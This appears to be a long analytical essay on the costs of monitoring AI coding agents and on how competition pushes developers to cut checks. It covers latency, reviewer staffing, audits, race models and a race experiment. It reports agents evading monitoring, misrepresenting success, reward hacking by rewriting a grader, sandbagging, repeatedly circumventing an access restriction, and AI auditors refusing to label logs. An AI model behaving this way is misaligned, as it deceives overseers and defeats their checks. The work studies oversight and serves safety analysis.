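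The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of it. OpenAI also expanded the monitors after the incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be. During the original tests, OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so slow detection wasn't the problem. The replay does suggest that asynchronous monitoring can be quick enough for an attack that takes a day or more, but an agent can delete a database in seconds.

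### The arithmetic of resampling

Suppose the operator resamples a share f of the steps, drawing k extra outputs for each to compare with the original or use in its place. Then:

added output tokens = f × k × number of steps × tokens per output

If the model writes k extra outputs on a fraction f of the steps, the number of tokens it writes grows by the fraction f × k. Four extra outputs on 10% of the steps add 40%. In the 100-step job, at 300 tokens per output, that is 12,000 tokens on top of 30,000. The total bill rises by less than 40% if the extra outputs can share one processed copy of the transcript, because the bill also covers reading it. Discarded outputs don't go into the transcript, so they don't make later steps more expensive.

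Resampling adds the same number of tokens whether the operator generates the extra outputs one after another or in parallel, but the delay differs. Generating k extra outputs one after another adds k writing times to the step. If all the outputs run in parallel, the operator waits only for the slowest. If writing times follow a normal distribution with an average of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, the slowest of four outputs takes 10.1 seconds on average, and the slowest of five takes 10.3.

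| Four extra outputs on ten of the 100 steps | Delay per resampled step | Delay over the job |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 32 seconds | 320 seconds (27%) |
| In parallel, after the original output | 10.1 seconds | 101 seconds (8%) |
| In parallel, together with the original | 2.3 seconds | 23 seconds (2%) |

Comparing the outputs takes further time in every case. Running them all together looks best only if the operator can predict which steps will be a problem, because the operator has to choose which steps to resample before seeing what the model proposes. An operator who can't predict this would have to resample all 100 steps, which would increase output by 400% and add a delay of 233 seconds, or 19%. Both increases are larger than those from waiting to see the original output and resampling ten steps.

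Generating outputs in parallel also needs spare hardware. On a busy server it takes capacity from other users, so some of the delay shifts to them. Resampling from recorded sessions, which OpenAI does to measure its models, doesn't delay anyone's task because the work is already finished.

### What speed sells for

Developers charge for speed. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz lists an Ultrafast mode, available at extra cost, among the main announcements at OpenAI's 2026 developer event. Developers also work to remove small delays that occur at every step. Tokenfeed, a technology site with a satirical tone, reports that OpenAI made agent workflows 40% faster, partly by keeping a connection open instead of making a new one for each request. The site isn't a strong source for the exact percentage, but the example is relevant because a synchronous check also adds time at every step.

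Suppose a fast tier doubles the speed at which the payroll agent's model writes. A step falls from 12 seconds to 8, and the job from 20 minutes to 13 minutes 20 seconds. If every step still waits 3 seconds for a check, the checks add five minutes, which is three quarters of the time the customer paid to save. The delay rises from 25% of the working time to 37.5%. Asynchronous monitoring also becomes less protective, because an agent on a longer job now takes 135 steps instead of 90 in the 18 minutes before a person looks. Faster agents therefore need faster monitors and faster responses to keep the same protection.

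The premium for a fast tier implies a rough market price for each minute saved. thezvi gives the standard price of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as $10 per million output tokens, so the 30,000 tokens in the job cost 30 cents. If a fast tier doubled that price (an invented premium), buyers would pay an extra 30 cents to save 6 minutes 40 seconds, or 4.5 cents a minute. At that rate, the delay from five minutes of checks would cost about 22 cents. That is a minimum, since some buyers would pay more, and it is far below the $5 cost of an engineer who sits and waits.

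Under race pressure, developers may cut the delay that monitoring causes before they cut anything else. Users notice delay at once and can compare it with a rival's product, but they can't see how much of the price goes to the monitor's computing. A developer can also remove the delay and keep the monitor by switching from synchronous to asynchronous monitoring. Coverage stays at 100%, so the company can still truthfully claim to monitor everything, and the computing bill hardly changes. However, the monitor no longer stops a harmful step before it takes effect.

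## The cost in people: reviewing alerts and carrying out audits

Somebody has to read the alerts that a monitor produces. The number of people an operator needs to deal with false alarms is:

reviewers = tasks per month × false-alarm rate × minutes per review ÷ minutes a reviewer has per month

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a month, a review takes 10 minutes, and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless tasks, it produces about 5,000 false alarms. Reviewing them takes 833 hours, or seven reviewers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, one reviewer can handle them in 83 hours.

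If a reviewer costs the company $10,000 a month (an invented figure, like the others here), each review costs about $14. Spread over every task, false alarms cost 69 cents at a 5% false-alarm rate and 7 cents at the lower rate. The payroll agent's computing cost $1.00 a task and its monitor's cost $0.20, so at 5% the reviewers cost more than three times as much as the monitor. It would be worth paying twice as much for a monitor that cut the rate to 3%, because the extra 20 cents of computing would save 28 cents of staff time.

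### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare, because there are so many more harmless tasks for it to get wrong:

share of alerts that are real = real cases flagged ÷ (real cases flagged + false alarms)

The rate of misbehaviour depends on which behaviours are counted. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them. Severe cases of misrepresenting success, such as claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one, were about as common. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer. The table assumes a monitor that catches 80% of real cases.

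| Tasks with misbehaviour | Real cases flagged per 100,000 tasks | Alerts that are real, at 5% false alarms | Alerts that are real, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,600 | 25% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 1.6% |

In the bottom row, at the 5% rate, reviewers dismiss about 600 alerts for every real one, which is most of a month's work for one person. Catching every real case instead of 80% would barely help. The figures in the last column are too favorable, since making the same monitor less sensitive usually means catching fewer real cases.

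OpenAI's figures from March 2026 are very different. Tarre reports that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) from its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, or 200 a month. Even if each took an hour to review, fewer than two reviewers could handle them. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced 200,000 alerts a month, which would have required nearly 280 reviewers.

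So monitoring on a large scale doesn't have to take many people. It is harder to know what OpenAI missed by sending so few cases to review. The monitor caught everything that employees had reported separately, along with some incidents they hadn't, but employees only report what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. If severe cases were as common in that traffic as in Zhang's sessions, 20 million trajectories would contain about 400,000 of each kind. The comparison is rough, because the two projects looked at different agents and defined severity differently. OpenAI may have sent so few cases to review because its agents behave better, its bar for a moderate alert is higher, or its monitor misses a lot, and the alert count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

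### Paging people at night

A page (an urgent call to whoever is on duty) needs an immediate response, while queued alerts can wait until morning. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. Calling engineers at home is cheaper, but they will tolerate only so many false alarms, and if alerts arrive evenly through the week, about three quarters of them fall outside a 40-hour working week.

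OpenAI had run into this limit by October 2026, when false alarms kept it from paging staff around the clock except for frontier training. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitored all its internal Codex traffic, so it had enough computing power to read everything its coding agents did. It left paging off for that traffic because the alerts weren't reliable enough to justify interrupting people.

This is partly because OpenAI has tuned the probes in its first layer to catch as much as possible, which produces more false alarms. The reviewing model also reads a random 5% of unflagged traffic, because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. OpenAI uses more computing to spare staff most of this work. It has added automated investigators, one kind to look for cases that need intervention and another to look for behaviour worth studying. They can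 read an agent's whole history and run code in a sandbox to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert anyone.

### What an audit involves

Pre-release audits mostly examine how a model behaves in constructed situations. OpenAI uses a fixed set of tests to check whether its agents get around explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. It also tracks warning signs during training, and its auditor agents search for misbehaviour that these tests don't cover.

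Rerunning a fixed test takes little staff time, but keeping it informative takes more. A newer model may detect that a test environment is artificial when its predecessor did not, so staff have to keep making the tests more realistic and checking that the results still predict behaviour in use. The results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was checking for complied with warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. It had expected more compliance in the tests, since a model might behave better when it detects that it is being observed.

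After the tests, people have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before outside release. Its Safety Advisory Group may also review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. Each new model requires this work again.

Public figures on staffing are sparse, but they suggest that audits use small teams. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. The tests included flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's findings in late August. The report lists eight authors, which gives a rough idea of the team's size but not of how many hours each person worked.

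Once a model is in use, audits cover its real activity and the safeguards around it. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and stages attacks on its monitors to see what they miss. The three-week review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026 took six researcher-weeks. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was similar in size. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the three of them worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, or at most 18 person-days there.

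An audit can be smaller still if the auditors only read what the company has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators. By contrast, The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could go further still by removing parts of the training data to see what changed. All of this would take up the time of the developer's staff as well as the investigators.

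Unlike alert review, an audit costs about the same however much people use the model. At $5,000 per researcher-week, an audit that takes six researcher-weeks costs $30,000. That is 0.3 cents per task for a developer whose model handles 10 million tasks, and $3 per task for a deployer with 10,000. The fee is trivial for a large developer. The main constraints are the shortage of people who can do the work and, if the release has to wait for the audit, a three-week delay.

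### How much of the reading AI can do

METR's investigators could not have read the evidence from the Hugging Face incident themselves. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that it consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, 45 of the reviewers in the earlier example would need a year to read 1,300 transcripts of that length, at a cost of about $5.4 million.

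The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in API credits (payment for using models through a developer's service). They repeatedly asked OpenAI for more capacity, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. This saved an enormous amount of labour, but they reported that the analysis agents were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol in particular often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They also had no robust protection against an analysis agent that tried to deceive them.

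Tests on labelled transcripts measure accuracy better. METR (2025) assembled 10,919 agent transcripts covering 403 tasks and 21 models. Its best monitors scored 0.96 at detecting reward hacking and 0.91 at detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The score is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

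A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one run, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass, and every AI auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking. The AI auditors missed some subtler cases. The sandbagging figure is less reliable than it looks, because most of those examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage the task, and real sandbagging might look different.

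Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. The difference comes from the false alarms. An operator who knows a monitor's error rates can correct for them without reviewing each alert:

true rate = (share of tasks flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

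If the monitor in the table flags 6.5% of tasks, the true rate is (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%. Calculating this doesn't require opening any of the 6,500 alerts, but someone has to review them all to find the 1,600 that are real.

The correction depends on knowing the error rates, which people normally establish by labelling examples. METR presumed 8,229 of its transcripts harmless without manually reviewing them, and expected about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor tested against those labels would seem to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Checking the transcripts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one reviewer more than eleven months.

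### What automated auditors still miss

More capable models are better at auditing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to judge ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. When misbehaviour is rare, starting from such a group roughly doubles the share of alerts that are real. GPT-5 found more of the problems than o3 and raised fewer false alarms, and o3 did better than o1, which wasn't capable enough for the job. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to those of human experts. An operator that can trust the ratings needs fewer reviewers, because it can leave the minor cases unread.

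Automated tools still need people to set them up and deal with their output. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that checked five agents' work for misuse of test data and raised 23 flags, few enough for a person to review in an afternoon. Another benchmark's judge searches agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and marks those cases for review. The 2026 paper also describes a seven-step procedure for developing a reliable log scanner, so a tool that costs almost nothing to run can still take some time to build.

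*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that audit models on their own. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same point and measure whether a tool improves the average result. This is hard to do with human auditors because there are few of them and each works differently.

Such agents are sensitive to how people brief them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving an automated auditor example transcripts raised the reward-hacking scores of the models it tested, while giving it a codebase lowered them. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of a paper about a reward-hacking benchmark. These results are tentative, because each combination had only about 20 runs. When the researchers applied their own scoring to another experiment, the codebase still lowered scores in three of four pairings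 of auditor and target, but the transcripts had no effect. Until this is better understood, someone has to choose the briefing and keep it the same across models, or a change in the briefing could look like a change in the model.

A judge that reads one log at a time will also miss some failures because, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, they only become visible when an auditor compares several logs. Simply giving an auditing agent the whole collection doesn't scale well. It is also unclear whether an audit would catch subtle sabotage. Anthropic says the main limitation of an audit exercise involving a model with a hidden goal of sabotage was that the sabotage was overt. AI auditors sometimes refuse the work altogether. Two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs in Hall and Thompson's study, though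 the researchers suspected that a different prompt would have solved this.

### Will cheaper computing reduce the need for staff?

Cheaper computing lets an operator run more automated checks before an alert reaches a person, so staff time per task should fall. Total staff time may still rise, because cheaper computing also makes it worthwhile to give agents more tasks. If the number of tasks quadruples while the false-alarm rate halves, the operator needs twice as many reviewers.

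Some review work reduces the amount needed later. In one case OpenAI described in March, an agent kept trying to get around an access restriction. Reviewers found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this, and OpenAI changed them. According to Tarre, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. The staffing formula doesn't account for the fact that a reviewer who finds a cause like this may spare colleagues hundreds of later alerts.

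Changing to a cheaper monitor can also create work. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said part of the advantage came from a prompt it had optimised for Sol. An operator who switches models to reduce computing costs may therefore have to pay someone to retune the prompt and test the result.

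Checking what the monitor misses takes the most staff time when the misbehaviour is rare. If reviewers read n randomly chosen tasks that the monitor didn't flag and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate among such tasks is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 reviews, or 50 hours at ten minutes each. For one in 10,000, it takes 30,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours, which is about three and a half years of one reviewer's time. The number of reviews needed doesn't grow with traffic, so a large developer can staff them more easily than a small deployer. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce the staff time unless another model does the reading, and then someone has to check what that model misses.

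Staff cost will probably fall to a small part of the total for common misbehaviour. It is more likely to remain the main constraint on monitoring for rare and serious misbehaviour, where nearly every alert is false and staff may need to respond to a real one at any hour.

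## How competition acts on the overhead

A firm that cares only about its own profit keeps a check if:

loss the firm itself avoids > cost of the check + business lost to rivals

The average loss a check avoids is the chance that it prevents a failure multiplied by what that failure would cost the firm. Harm to anyone else counts only if it leads to refunds, lawsuits or lost customers. Race pressure comes from the business a firm loses to competitors because of the check, which a monopolist can ignore. Customers may leave because the checked service costs more, runs more slowly or interrupts them with false alarms. Checking can also bring a net gain in business if customers prefer a supplier that does it.

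### Two firms and one monitor

Two companies sell similar coding agents. Each spends $500,000 a month on computing for them, and would make a profit of $1 million if it ran no monitor and nothing went wrong. A monitor with a 20% overhead costs $100,000 a month and prevents failures that would cost the firm $150,000 on average. If only one firm runs the monitor, customers worth $80,000 a month in profit move to the other. (All these figures are invented.) The monthly profits are then:

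| | Firm B keeps the monitor | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the monitor** | A: $900,000, B: $900,000 | A: $820,000, B: $930,000 |
| **Firm A drops it** | A: $930,000, B: $820,000 | A: $850,000, B: $850,000 |

Each firm earns $900,000 if both keep the monitor and $850,000 if both drop it. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm makes $30,000 more by dropping the monitor, whatever the other does. So both drop it and end up $50,000 worse off. The rule gives the same answer, because $150,000 is less than $100,000 + $80,000.

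If the overhead is 1% and everything else stays the same, the monitor costs $5,000. Because $150,000 is more than $85,000, each firm earns $65,000 more by keeping the monitor, whatever its rival does. The break-even overhead in this example is 14%.

A low computing cost isn't always enough to make a firm keep a monitor, though. If the monitor saved the firm only $60,000 a month but lost it $80,000 of business, the firm would drop it even if it were free to run. A synchronous check that uses hardly any computing but makes customers wait could have this effect.

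The firms also compete again next month, which makes dropping the monitor less attractive. If A drops it and B follows a month later, A gains $30,000 and then loses $50,000 every month. But rivals can't easily see a company's coverage. If B takes six months to find out, A has gained $180,000, and both firms would have to go unmonitored for nearly four months to cancel that gain. If A expects to have won the market by then, the threat of B following may not deter it.

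### What a small advantage is worth

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this problem. The models give different results on whether a small overhead matters, mostly because they differ in how much a slight advantage helps a firm win.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad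 as a disaster.

Safety erodes in this model because any precaution lowers a team's score, and teams would rather win than see a rival win. Full safety costs one point, so μ determines how expensive it is. If μ is 5, full safety costs a fifth of the highest possible capability, and if μ is 100, it costs a hundredth. Putting these values into the formulas, with an enmity of 1, gives the following chances of disaster:

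| What each team knows | 2 teams, safety costs 20% | 5 teams, 20% | 2 teams, 1% | 5 teams, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 5.3% | 16.7% | 0.01% | Below 0.0001% |
| Every team's capability | 18.7% | 38.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, reducing the safety overhead from 20% to 1% cuts the risk by a factor of more than 15.

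Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its precautions based on how far ahead it is of the second-placed team. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead (up to a maximum of 1), so a team ahead by 0.1 takes almost no precautions, however capable it is.

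Extra teams usually increase the risk, partly because they narrow the gap between the top two. The zeros in the first row also depend on the number of teams. With ten teams and a 20% cost, each would choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and safety costs little, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to win without skimping on safety. AI developers publish test results and can try each other's products, so their situation is probably closest to the bottom row, although they can't see what the others haven't released.

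The 20% and 1% in the table are losses of capability, and a check that uses 20% more computing may reduce capability by less than 20%. The percentages are useful for comparing the cases, but I wouldn't treat them as forecasts.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The two competing developers split each round's revenue in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and it earns nothing in any round in which it is found out. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, so more profitable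 behaviour spreads.

When the prize is close and much larger than the regular revenue, developers as a group gain from being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between these two values, everyone would gain from safety, but the population moves away from it.

The table applies this to overheads of 1% and 20% (s = 1.01 and s = 1.2). The long-race rows use Han and colleagues' payoffs and assume that the check costs 1% or 20% of a firm's normal revenue, that the distant prize is negligible and that nobody gets caught.

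| Risk of a setback above which... | 1% overhead | 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Short race: safety is better for the group | 1% | 17% |
| Short race: safe behaviour spreads | 67% | 72% |
| Long race: safety is better for the group | 1% | 20% |
| Long race: always-safe developers win out over always-unsafe ones | 1.5% | 28% |

In the short race, a 1% overhead does almost as much damage as a 20% one, because the faster developer takes the whole prize, however small its lead. If the two developers were equally fast, they would share the prize, and any risk of a setback would favour the safe one. If the other developer is even slightly faster, that risk must exceed about 67% to favour the safe one. In the long race, being 1% faster brings in only slightly more revenue, so a check with a small overhead can survive.

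A developer's beliefs about the AI race may affect whether it keeps monitoring more than the cost of monitoring does. A company that expects to sell AI services for decades has little reason to drop a check that adds 1% overhead. A company that thinks the first firm to automate AI research will win everything might drop it, even if that belief is wrong.

In a short race, adding developers widens the range of conditions in which safety is better for all of them but doesn't spread. Han and colleagues also found that developers in a long race are too cautious under some conditions. But they measure welfare as the average payoff to the racers, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

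*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a less abrupt contest. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a small disadvantage lowers that chance only slightly. Safety still suffers because a firm that spends less on it can perform better relative to its rivals.

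In one of the paper's examples, performance grows with the square root of computing. Under that assumption, if two equal firms have the same computing budget and one adds a check with a 1% overhead, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 49.9%. A 20% overhead lowers it to 47.7%. If a disaster would make the firm lose only its chance at the prize, the 1% check is worth keeping when it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 0.25 percentage points, and the 20% check when it lowers it by at least about 4.6 points. A firm that would lose more than the prize in a disaster would accept a smaller reduction in risk.

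Jensen and colleagues also model a "safety tax", measured by a parameter θ, which makes safety harder to achieve as performance improves. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, cheaper computing makes two identical firms safer only if θ is below 1. Doubling the computing spent on each raises the odds of a safe outcome by 19% when θ is 0.5, but lowers them by 16% when θ is 1.5, because the more capable system has become harder to make safe. Overall risk could therefore rise even as monitors get cheaper every year.

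In Jensen and colleagues' model, giving just one firm a small discount on computing can reduce safety, but a very large discount gives the firm such a lead that it can concentrate on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a comfortable lead also takes more care. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, so the claims describe those cases and aren't proofs.

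### If every firm would suffer the same disaster

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger may not stop a race by itself. If a disaster would hurt all the competitors equally, whoever caused it, a firm faces the same harm whether it deploys first or lets a rival do so. The harm cancels out when the firm compares the two options, so making the disaster larger doesn't deter anyone.

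The effect of competition depends on whether a firm's own caution reduces the danger. Suppose each of two firms has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost both of them $100 million. If the two risks are independent, a monitor that removes one firm's risk saves that firm about $1 million in expected losses, even if its rival does nothing. Now suppose instead that only the first system deployed can cause the disaster, and that the rival will deploy an equally risky one as soon as the firm delays. Caution then saves the firm nothing. Everyday monitoring of coding agents looks more like the case with independent risks. Tan's argument is stronger for a final race to build a single decisive system.

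*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. In its model, racing is stable when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects from the other. A higher hazard makes a slowdown easier to sustain. Tan's result is the opposite because it assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. Faster progress on safety also helps, but both firms could still race.

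In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Both effects seem plausible. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a firm to cut corners, but firms that have agreed to be careful need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Information about a rival's checks could therefore be more useful for safety than information about its capabilities.

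### An experiment with 338 people

All of this is theory, and so far there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks, but that is opinion. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

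Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

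Unsafe choices also raised a player's private risk of a setback, which applied only to players who won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race.

In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always unsafe can expect only 6.8. But a player who chooses unsafe development just once against an always-safe rival can expect about 99 points, with a 10% risk of a setback, because the player with even a tiny lead takes the whole prize, as in the short race that Han and colleagues modelled. A high maximum risk therefore does little to discourage an occasional unsafe move.

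Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

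The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants weren't behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it isn't significant in the regressions that control for participants' characteristics. The researchers also recruited the three groups at different times, and the groups differed in make-up. South Africans, for example, were 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference is due to the lower risk.

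The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their predictions had failed. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 70%. In a separate regression that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect some pairs playing more unsafely throughout.

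The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step by which a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but this was significant (p = 0.048) only in the version of the regression that also accounted for each participant's first move. In the simpler versions, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafely, though not significantly so. "Drives" in the title is too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as effects of one round on the next.

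Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. A game like this can test whether a proposed mechanism works on real people at all. This one gives some reason to doubt that raising the private risk is enough to make competitors careful, and some reason to think that they copy each other. It can't show how large these effects would be in a company, where the stakes are much higher than £2, decisions pass through several people, and customers and regulators may react. Participants also saw their rival's choice after every round. An AI company usually sees when a rival releases a model, but not whether it has switched off a monitor, so it may respond to the rival's speed without knowing how the rival achieved it.

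### Emissions tests and nuclear plants

Older industries offer evidence about real firms. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle-emissions testing in New York State, where private garages decide whether a car is clean enough to stay on the road. The garages have a conflict of interest, because drivers want to pass and can take their repair business elsewhere. It used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars.

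Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the effect is due to cars being cleaner where there are more garages. Competition made more difference for older cars, whose tailpipe tests are easier to manipulate than the computerised tests on newer ones. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. New garages were more lenient than established ones. Each extra competitor mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth.

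In terms of the keep-or-drop rule, strict testing lost a garage business and saved it very little, because other people breathed the pollution and the state caught few cheats. An AI developer is in a similar position if its monitor often interrupts legitimate work and the harm it prevents would fall on strangers. If the parallel holds, newer companies with few customers to lose would be the first to relax such a monitor. The parallel holds less well for a monitor that catches broken code, because customers want those errors caught. Bennett and colleagues also cite research in which competition improved service, for instance by leading supermarkets to keep more goods in stock.

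Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. In the United States, about half of the reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, and some measures improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while shut down, so faults that endanger the public also lose its owner a great deal of money. Federal inspectors also kept watching every plant, so the result is evidence about competition under close inspection, and AI developers have mostly not faced such inspection.

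## What developers run, and what they have cut or added

AI developers have no federal inspectors on site, so outsiders learn about their internal checks mostly from the developers themselves. Developers post about monitors they have added but seldom mention switching one off. Competition may still have weakened these checks, because a company can cut most of a monitor's cost without switching it off.

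### Four ways a check can shrink

An operator can have the monitor read less of the work, use a weaker monitor, run the review later, or have people look at fewer of the alerts. The payroll company could do any of these and still describe its monitoring truthfully:

| What shrinks | The change at the payroll company | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor reads one task in twenty instead of every task | "We monitor our coding agents" |
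| Strength of the monitor | A smaller model reads the transcripts | "We monitor every task" |
| Timing | The monitor reads transcripts overnight instead of holding back each edit | "We monitor every task" |
| Human attention | Engineers read ten alerts a day instead of all fifty | "Our engineers review alerts" |

The effects multiply. If stopping a bad step takes a person, then:

share of bad steps stopped in time = coverage × detection rate × share of alerts that people read × share they read in time

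Suppose all four start at 100% and the company lets each one fall to 80%. It then stops 41% of bad steps (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although no single change looks drastic. The formula treats the four as independent, so it underestimates the share stopped when an operator makes the cuts only on low-risk work.

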